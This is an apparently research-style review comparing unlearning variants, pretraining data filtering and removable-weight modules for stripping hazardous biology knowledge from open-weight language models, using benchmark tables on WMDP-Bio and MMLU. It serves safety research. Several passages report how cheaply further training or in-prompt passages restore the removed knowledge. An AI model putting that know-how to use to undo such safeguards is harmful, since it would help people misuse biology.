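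NPO's advantage over GradDiff is less certain on hazardous biology. NPO kept far more general knowledge in the *GROM* test, but GradDiff had collapsed completely in that run. When *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* compared the two on Zephyr-7B, both reached 0.27 on WMDP-Bio, and NPO's MMLU accuracy was only one point higher.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) weakens the push for each token separately by multiplying its ascent term by p^α, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token and α is a setting. At α = 1, the push becomes p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the model forgets the token. In the same test on Zephyr-7B, WGA also reached 0.27 on WMDP-Bio, but its MMLU score was five points higher than GradDiff's.

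### Blocking the next-best answer

NPO and WGA still only lower the probability of the forget text. Because of the squeezing effect, much of that probability moves to outputs that were already likely, which are often paraphrases of the forget text.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example from TOFU in which a small Llama model, after NPO, still correctly stated which language an invented author writes in, but in different words. Measures based on wording and probability scored this as substantial forgetting. In general, answers about the forgotten authors after NPO stayed much closer in meaning to the original answers than those of a retrained model.

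The paper's remedy is to push down the model's own favourite alternatives too. It has two versions. BS-T works on tokens, and replaces the single true token in the forget loss with a mixture:

(1 − λ) · true token + λ · the model's most probable tokens

λ is a number between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then lowers the probability of the whole mixture. BS-S works on longer text. The model generates several high-confidence answers to each forget prompt, and the developer adds them to the forget set.

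The comparison on Zephyr-7B used a retain term with every method:

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MMLU points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 0.27 | 0.43 | 15 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.44 | 14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.44 | 14 |
| WGA | 0.27 | 0.48 | 10 |
| BS-T | 0.26 | 0.52 | 6 |
| BS-S | 0.26 | 0.54 | 4 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.55 | 3 |

BS-T and BS-S do less damage than the simpler methods, which is surprising because they target more text. The MMLU results suggest that they don't suppress ordinary language on a large scale, even though many of the continuations they target, those a model confidently gives for a biology paper, are harmless.

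### Balancing two gradients of unequal length

A fixed forget weight doesn't account for the size of the gradients. If the forget gradient is ten times as large as the retain gradient, GradDiff with β = 1 pushes ten times as hard towards forgetting as towards retaining. The ratio of the two gradients' sizes also changes during training.

Bu and colleagues address this with normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), which divides each gradient by its own length before subtracting:

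g = g_r ÷ |g_r| − g_f ÷ |g_f|

This is GradDiff with β = |g_r| ÷ |g_f|, recalculated at every step, except that the step size differs. In the earlier two-parameter example, the retain gradient has a length of about 2.24 and the forget gradient about 3.16, so β is about 0.71. This is between 0.5 and 1, the range in which the forget loss rises and the retain loss doesn't.

It always falls inside the window. For a small step, the retain loss changes by −η|g_r|(1 − cosine) and the forget loss by +η|g_f|(1 − cosine), where the cosine is of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the retain loss can't rise and the forget loss can't fall. If the gradients point in the same direction, the update is zero.

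The guarantee holds only for small steps, so NGDiff also sets the learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss at the current parameters, one step ahead and one step back. It then fits a parabola through the three values and chooses the step size that reaches the parabola's lowest point. For example, if the retain loss is 2.00 now, 1.97 one step ahead and 2.05 one step back, the parabola is lowest two steps ahead, so the learning rate doubles.

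Bu and colleagues report that NGDiff gives 40% higher utility at a similar level of forgetting on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. They also tested it on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and Harry Potter books, but not on hazardous biology.

NGDiff does not fix two of GradDiff's problems. It protects only what the current retain batch measures. The forget half of the update also always has a length of 1, however much the model has forgotten, so the forgetting steps shrink only if the learning rate falls.

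### Removing the part that conflicts

Another approach is to remove from the forget gradient whatever would raise the retain loss. A method called PCGrad introduced this kind of projection in 2020 for training one model on several tasks, and *GRU* (2025) adapts the idea to unlearning. The projected forget gradient is:

g_f′ = g_f − (g_f·g_r ÷ |g_r|²) · g_r

In the two-parameter example, projection gives (3, 1) − (5 ÷ 5) × (1, 2) = (2, −1), which is at right angles to the retain gradient. To first order, moving in that direction does not change the retain loss. With the usual retain step added, an update at β = 14 raises the forget loss by 6.5 and lowers the retain loss by 0.5. Without projection, the same β raised the retain loss by 6.5.

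The projected update is still a combination of the same two gradients, despite the apparently large gain. Bu and colleagues list PCGrad as a form of GradDiff whose weight changes at every step. In the example, projection at β = 14 points in the same direction as plain GradDiff at β = 0.93 but takes a larger step. Projection therefore keeps the effective weight below the upper end of the window, whatever β the developer picks.

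Xiao and colleagues propose a stricter rule called SAGO. It compares the forget and retain updates one parameter at a time and keeps the forget update only where both have the same sign. In the two-parameter example, the signs differ on both parameters, so SAGO would discard the forget update entirely. In a real model with billions of parameters, the signs match on many of them. On WMDP, SAGO's combined update stayed closer to the retain gradient than those of the other methods tested, including PCGrad. GradDiff's update followed the forget gradient most closely.

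Other methods protect the model's activations on the retain texts by restricting changes to the null space of those activations, meaning the directions they don't use. A change that acts only in those directions doesn't affect how the model processes the retain texts. *KUDA* (2026) uses a relaxed form of this projection, and its forget and retain gradients stayed nearly perpendicular to each other throughout 600 steps on WMDP.

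*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses the null space without any gradient ascent on the model's loss. Its method, UUE, works like this:

1. Run the retain texts through the model and record the activations in several middle layers as a matrix H.
2. Find the directions that these activations barely use. These are the eigenvectors of H·Hᵀ whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ.
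3. Insert an adapter after the feed-forward part of each chosen layer. An adapter is a small matrix that multiplies the activations, and at first it leaves them unchanged.
4. Work out which activations would make the forget text more likely, then change the adapter to move the activations towards their opposite. Allow only changes E that act in the directions found in step 2.

The restriction limits the effect on the retain activations:

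|E·H| ≤ √γ · |E|

A smaller γ protects the retain texts better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting. The objective moves the activations towards a fixed target, so it has a minimum, unlike GradDiff's. A formula gives the best change directly, without a long run of training steps.

On Zephyr-7B, UUE lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 0.64 to 0.37 and the MMLU score from 0.61 to 0.49. In the same experiment, GradDiff lowered WMDP-Bio to 0.25 but also lowered MMLU to 0.27. UUE preserved much more general knowledge, partly because it stopped well short of removing all the hazardous biology knowledge.

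The paper also reports that UUE beat RMU, which scored 0.41 on WMDP-Bio and 0.42 on MMLU. RMU did much better in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, where it scored 0.29 and 0.55, so the win isn't convincing. The MMLU scores may not be comparable, because the UUE paper concentrates on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but that can't explain the difference on WMDP-Bio. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UUE scored 0.32 on WMDP-Bio and 0.59 on MMLU. Che and colleagues tested RMU on the same model and found the same MMLU accuracy but a lower WMDP-Bio accuracy of 0.26.

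UUE also has a drawback for open-weight models. All the unlearning is in the adapters, so removing them restores the original model. A developer would have to multiply each adapter into the preceding weight matrix before publishing the weights.

### Pushing on fewer words

GradDiff pushes on every token in a forget text, including "the" and "of". Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, give more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain what comes next. They measure uncertainty with entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In a text of n tokens, the weight of token i is:

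n · H_i ÷ (H_1 + … + H_n)

H_i is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. If four tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, their weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2. The weights always average 1, so the method shifts the push from some tokens to others without changing the total weight.

Koh and colleagues tested this on StableLM Zephyr 3B, a small open-weight model. For each method, they picked a version with an MMLU accuracy of about 35%, so that the WMDP-Bio scores would show which method removed the most hazardous knowledge for the same damage to general ability. All the methods had a retain loss, so unweighted ascent is in effect GradDiff. "Named entities only" means that ascent acted only on names and similar terms picked out by a language-processing program.

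| Method | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| Unweighted ascent | 39.8 | 35.1 |
| WGA | 38.7 | 36.2 |
| NPO | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| Entropy weighting | 36.5 | 35.2 |
| Named entities only | 36.5 | 35.1 |

Entropy weighting beat unweighted ascent by a modest 3.4 points, or about 43 questions, and a cruder rule based on names did equally well. Even with the best methods, the model still scored 11 points above guessing after losing about half of its lead over guessing on MMLU.

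Entropy may also pick the wrong words in a biology paper. It is high when the model has no confident prediction for a word, so a hazardous fact that the model has learned well may have low entropy and receive little weight. On TOFU, entropy separated the words that contain the answer from the rest better than the other rules tested, but those were short answers about invented people. WGA uses nearly the opposite rule, giving more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, and it also did slightly better than unweighted ascent.

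### Taking better steps

Ordinary optimisers don't directly measure curvature, so their steps can overshoot where the loss curves sharply. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, use an optimiser called Sophia that allows for this. It changes each parameter by:

−η · clip(m ÷ max(γh, ε), 1)

Here m is a running average of the parameter's slope, h is a running estimate of its curvature, and γ and ε are settings. The clip function limits the result to between −1 and 1. Suppose γ is 1 and two parameters both have a slope of 2. With a curvature of 10, the first parameter's result is 0.2. With a curvature of 0.5, the second's would be 4, but clipping reduces it to 1. The method uses these steps for descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set.

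GradDiff removed far more of the model's knowledge about the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark when it used a curvature-based optimiser instead of an ordinary one. The change also raised accuracy on questions about real authors from 71% to 78%, so the model lost less knowledge outside the retain set. But the model answered a sample question about a forgotten author with a string of opening brackets.

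The choice of forget loss affected how much the model retained more than the choice of optimiser did. NPO with an ordinary optimiser scored 16% on the forget questions and 80.75% on the retain questions, while GradDiff with Sophia scored 72.25% on the retain questions. Switching NPO to Sophia raised its retain score by only half a point. Jia and colleagues also tested unlearning on copyrighted books and toxic language, but not on hazardous biology.

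### What an automated search found

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) automates the search for better losses. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, writes loss functions as short programs. The software runs unlearning with each loss and scores the resulting model, weighting forgetting and utility equally. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then revises the best losses. Each search tested 65 losses and took 10 to 20 hours on two GPUs.

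For hazardous biology, the search chose this loss, trained for 300 steps:

1.5 · (ln π_f − ln π_f,original) − (ln π_r − ln π_r,original)

π_f and π_r are the probabilities that the model in training gives to forget and retain texts, and "original" marks the same probabilities from the original model. The original model's probabilities don't change during training, so they have no effect on the gradient, although Batorski and Swoboda say that the comparison with the original model reduces drift. Without the original model's probabilities, the loss is GradDiff with β = 1.5.

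The best loss from a separate search on TOFU was also GradDiff in disguise, with β = 1.2. Batorski and Swoboda tried it on hazardous biology too, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Loss | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| GradDiff baseline | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Found on WMDP (GradDiff, β = 1.5) | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Found on TOFU (GradDiff, β = 1.2) | 0.33 | 0.62 |

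GradDiff with settings from the search kept twice as much MMLU accuracy as the GradDiff baseline. In the last row, the model lost 40 points on WMDP-Bio and only 3 on MMLU. These are the best published scores for GradDiff on this benchmark.

The forget set consisted of the WMDP-Bio questions themselves, which Li and colleagues had ruled out because a model can learn to avoid particular answers without losing the knowledge behind them. The search also picked its losses by their scores on the same questions. Using these questions as the forget set may explain much of the low damage, because training a model to get a multiple-choice answer wrong targets only a few tokens, while unlearning from research papers targets thousands of ordinary words.

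The comparison with the baselines is also uncertain, because the scores for the original model, GradDiff and NPO are identical to those in *GROM*. These scores may come, in both papers, from the same earlier runs that used a different forget set.

Searches on other benchmarks found different losses. For 20 TOFU authors, the best loss used the ratio of the new probability to the original one, so its gradient shrinks as the model forgets, much as in NPO. For news articles, the best loss was capped. The TOFU loss with β = 1.2 did badly on news articles and novels, which supports Batorski and Swoboda's view that no single loss suits every unlearning problem.

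### Does any variant catch up with RMU?

BS-S comes very close to RMU on multiple-choice tests. On Zephyr-7B, it recovered 11 of the 12 MMLU points that separated GradDiff from RMU, and its WMDP-Bio accuracy was slightly lower than RMU's. BS-S forgot about as much as GradDiff did, so its higher MMLU score reflects a better trade-off, not just weaker unlearning. But this is one result on one model, from the paper that introduced BS-S.

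NGDiff and simple projection are less likely to change the trade-off itself. Both reweight the same two gradients at each step, which should find better settings for GradDiff and avoid the worst ones. The automated search shows how valuable that can be, but neither method adds any information about abilities that the retain set leaves out.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) tested 12 methods on WMDP with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then varied the settings of the strongest method in each family to compare the trade-off between forgetting and utility. At reasonable levels of utility, RMU had a better trade-off than SimNPO, the strongest of the methods that, like GradDiff, make forget text less likely.

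Success on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, is a poor guide to which variant a developer should use to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Dorna and colleagues ranked methods on TOFU by how little the models remembered and how much utility they kept. GradDiff came first with 0.87, ahead of NPO with 0.69 and RMU with 0.53. The ranking did not penalise a model for becoming more wrong than one retrained without the target data. Leaving out that penalty suits hazardous biology, but RMU has usually beaten GradDiff there.

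Fluency remains the largest gap in the evidence. A variant could score well on MMLU and still write as badly as Che and colleagues' GradDiff model. BS-T and BS-S did produce more natural answers than the comparison methods, but that test used TOFU's questions about invented authors rather than hazardous biology.

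## What are the alternatives for a developer who will publish the weights?

A developer who hasn't trained the model yet has better options than GradDiff. They can filter hazardous biology out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Or they can train the model to store that knowledge in a separate part of its weights, and delete that part before release. In tests, restoring the knowledge took more additional training after either approach than after unlearning, and both did little harm to the model's other abilities. But a determined person can still restore the knowledge, and neither approach works on a model that has already been trained.

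### Filtering the pretraining data

The main test of filtering for hazardous biology is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. It came out in August 2025 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The filter has two stages:

1. Software searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out from Li and colleagues' forget set. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data. More than 90% of documents pass at this point.
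2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the kind of knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. The filter discards those above a threshold.

On a varied set of test documents, the list of terms flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier is meant to identify the harmless documents among those flagged so that they can be kept. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

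The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model saw unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and threw out every flagged document, which removed between 8% and 9.4% of the data at each stage of training. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the last stage of training only, where it reduced the share removed to about 5%. The table gives accuracy in percent:

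| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

The first row covers only 868 of the WMDP-Bio questions. The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the full test right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. This shortcut is another reason to doubt that a score of 25% after unlearning reflects only a lack of biology knowledge, because a model without that knowledge could still score much higher by choosing the longest answer.

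Filtering reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing when the model couldn't compare the answer choices. On multiple choice, the filtered models kept at least half of the original lead over guessing, and representation rerouting (RR) removed more of that lead. But filtering lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.7 points, while GradDiff lowered them by 12 in the main comparison.

These models were weak, and the researchers stopped training them soon after the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. The models also had no chat training, so there is no MT-Bench score to compare with GradDiff's. Still, filtering has no obvious way to ruin a model's fluency, because the model only learns to predict ordinary text.

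Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried something similar on a wider range of weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model kept its useful capabilities, but the reduction in harmful ones was again partial, with accuracy on a test of them falling by 33% relative to the guessing baseline.

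### How long the ignorance lasts

The advantage of filtering is clearer when someone trains the published model further. *Deep Ignorance* reports that a few hundred training steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as the versions protected with RR resisted.

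Further training on harmless text left the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores unchanged but quickly removed RR's protection. One would expect this if the filtered models mostly lacked the knowledge, while the RR models still contained it in an inaccessible form.

Ten thousand steps is still not much training in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the person already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

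*Deep Ignorance* accepts that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. It argues that the data is likely to be the real obstacle, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the barrier, because it includes expert-written test questions that an attacker wouldn't need.

### What a filtered model can still do

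A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. One test of this used 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with RR did not, because RR disrupts how a model processes any hazardous text, including text in the prompt.

Combining filtering with RR protected against more kinds of misuse than either did alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the relevant passages.

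They argue that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That seems fair for looking up a single fact. The argument is less reassuring for a capable model that can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or connect several papers, and the test didn't measure either ability.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would work better than just leaving the hazardous knowledge out. It gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised scores on questions about hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that even false biology text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test.

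### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document from the training data also removes its harmless parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. In models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve biology.

A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. The software then either replaces them with a placeholder or leaves them in place but excludes them from the loss, so the model reads them without learning to predict them.

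Filtering tokens damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Replacing the tokens left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology, but nothing noticeable in other subjects.

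The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After this training, the model filtered with the placeholder method refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary requests.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller durability advantage for document filtering than *Deep Ignorance* did. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the placeholder method took 13 times as many tokens of further training as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The two studies don't directly conflict, because Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical text instead of test scores and compared filtering with a different unlearning method. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that document filtering always gives a tenfold improvement.

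### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Any filter misses some documents, and the model learns from them. Filtering also leaves the developer without a version of the model that knows virology, and a vaccine laboratory might want one. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to solve both problems by controlling where in the model the knowledge is stored.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small set of parameters for the unwanted subject before training begins. Call these θ_removable and the rest θ_general. What happens in each training step depends on the label of the text:

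- If the text belongs to the unwanted subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but only θ_removable changes. The software computes the gradient as usual and sets the part for θ_general to zero.
- If the text is clearly harmless, the software sets θ_removable to zero while the model makes its prediction, and only θ_general changes.
- If the label is uncertain, both parts change as in ordinary training.

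When training ends, the developer permanently sets θ_removable to zero.

All of these steps use gradient descent. The model learns the hazardous subject in the normal way, and the developer then removes it in a single operation, with no forget weight to choose or stopping point to find. The rule for harmless text also prepares the model for the deletion, because it trains θ_general to work alone. With GradDiff, by contrast, the developer starts with knowledge spread throughout the model and tries to remove it by raising a loss that has no upper limit.

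Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. The method made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did after RMU, and about as much as it did for a model trained with a strict filter.

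The method can beat filtering because it tolerates missing labels. Once biology knowledge has begun to collect in the removable part of the model, unlabelled biology text mostly changes that part too. In a test on a smaller model that had to forget Spanish, 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabelled. After the removable part was deleted, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens.

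Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to the feed-forward part of every layer:

layer output = general part + m₁ · module₁ + m₂ · module₂ + …

Each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if they delete it. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, while filtering would need a separate run for each version.

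Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the paper's main realistic experiment, however, the general weights also learned from about half of the batches on the special subjects. Letting them learn from more of these batches improves the complete model's knowledge of a subject but separates that knowledge less cleanly from the general weights.

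Even so, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The two methods also held up about equally well against a small amount of further training, although Roland and colleagues expect a larger effort to restore some of the knowledge in either case. When only half of the training data had labels, GRAM was clearly better: on the removed subjects, its model performed like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Neither figure is close to zero, partly because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general knowledge of English.

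Before publishing the weights, the developer must delete the module from the files, because a user could switch a disabled one back on. A developer who wants only one version can get a similar result from filtering, with simpler engineering. GRAM is more useful to a developer who wants to keep a complete model for trusted users and publish a reduced one.

The developer could also train a general model on filtered data, then teach it each withheld subject in a separate LoRA adapter and publish the model without the adapters. This method matched GRAM in most tests, but did worse when labels were missing or several subjects were active at once.

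These results all measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer questions or hold a conversation. Nobody yet knows whether the separation lasts through chat training. Anthropic calls the work preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model, and isn't sure it ever will.

### What protein models add

The strongest evidence against relying on filtering comes from a different kind of model, the protein language model, which reads proteins as strings of amino acids and learns to predict hidden ones. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some already leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

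Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of this kind from scratch, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data mainly reduced what the models learned about those proteins. One test measured how well the models' predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

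Further training then restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost was higher for larger models but never exceeded about $80. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that models can sometimes recover excluded knowledge rapidly.

This result may not hold for language models. Protein sequences are already sorted by organism in public databases, and the $80 doesn't include finding them. Useful text about hazardous biology is much harder to collect and label. A protein model also learns statistical patterns in sequences, while the worry about a language model is that it will explain methods and help someone fix mistakes. The study covers one model design, with one training run per model, and doesn't measure anyone's ability to cause harm.

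But the results for language models and protein models are more alike than the papers' descriptions suggest. *Deep Ignorance* calls its filtered models highly resistant because it compares them with models that underwent unlearning. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "not durable" based on the estimated cost of undoing it, which is about as low for the language model as for the protein models.

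Larger models might change this. Filtering had a bigger effect on larger models in both the protein study and Rathi and Radford's work on medicine. The results on durability conflict. As model size increased, the share of the original training needed to undo the filtering rose for the protein models but fell for the language models. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models have.

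### How the options compare

| | GradDiff | Filtering | Removable weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Short fine-tuning runs, plus a search for good settings | Under 1% extra computing on a new training run | About 5–6% extra in one test, plus more complex training |
| Harm to other abilities | Severe, especially to fluency | At most 1.7 points of MMLU | Small, but measured only by text prediction |
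| Resistance to further training | Low: 93% of the lost accuracy returned | Higher than for unlearning, but still cheap to overcome | Similar to filtering, in small models |
| Works on a finished model | Yes | No | No |

A developer who is about to train a model has little reason to choose GradDiff. Filtering adds almost no compute at that stage, and the developer can add RR afterwards to make the model less able to use hazardous text in a prompt.

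Once the model exists, filtering means training a replacement from scratch, which for the *Deep Ignorance* models would take about 120 times as much computation as the filter. Many developers also start from someone else's open-weight model and can't change its pretraining. GradDiff needs only the finished weights and two small collections of text, but RMU and RR need no more than that, and in the main comparison both left the model able to write.
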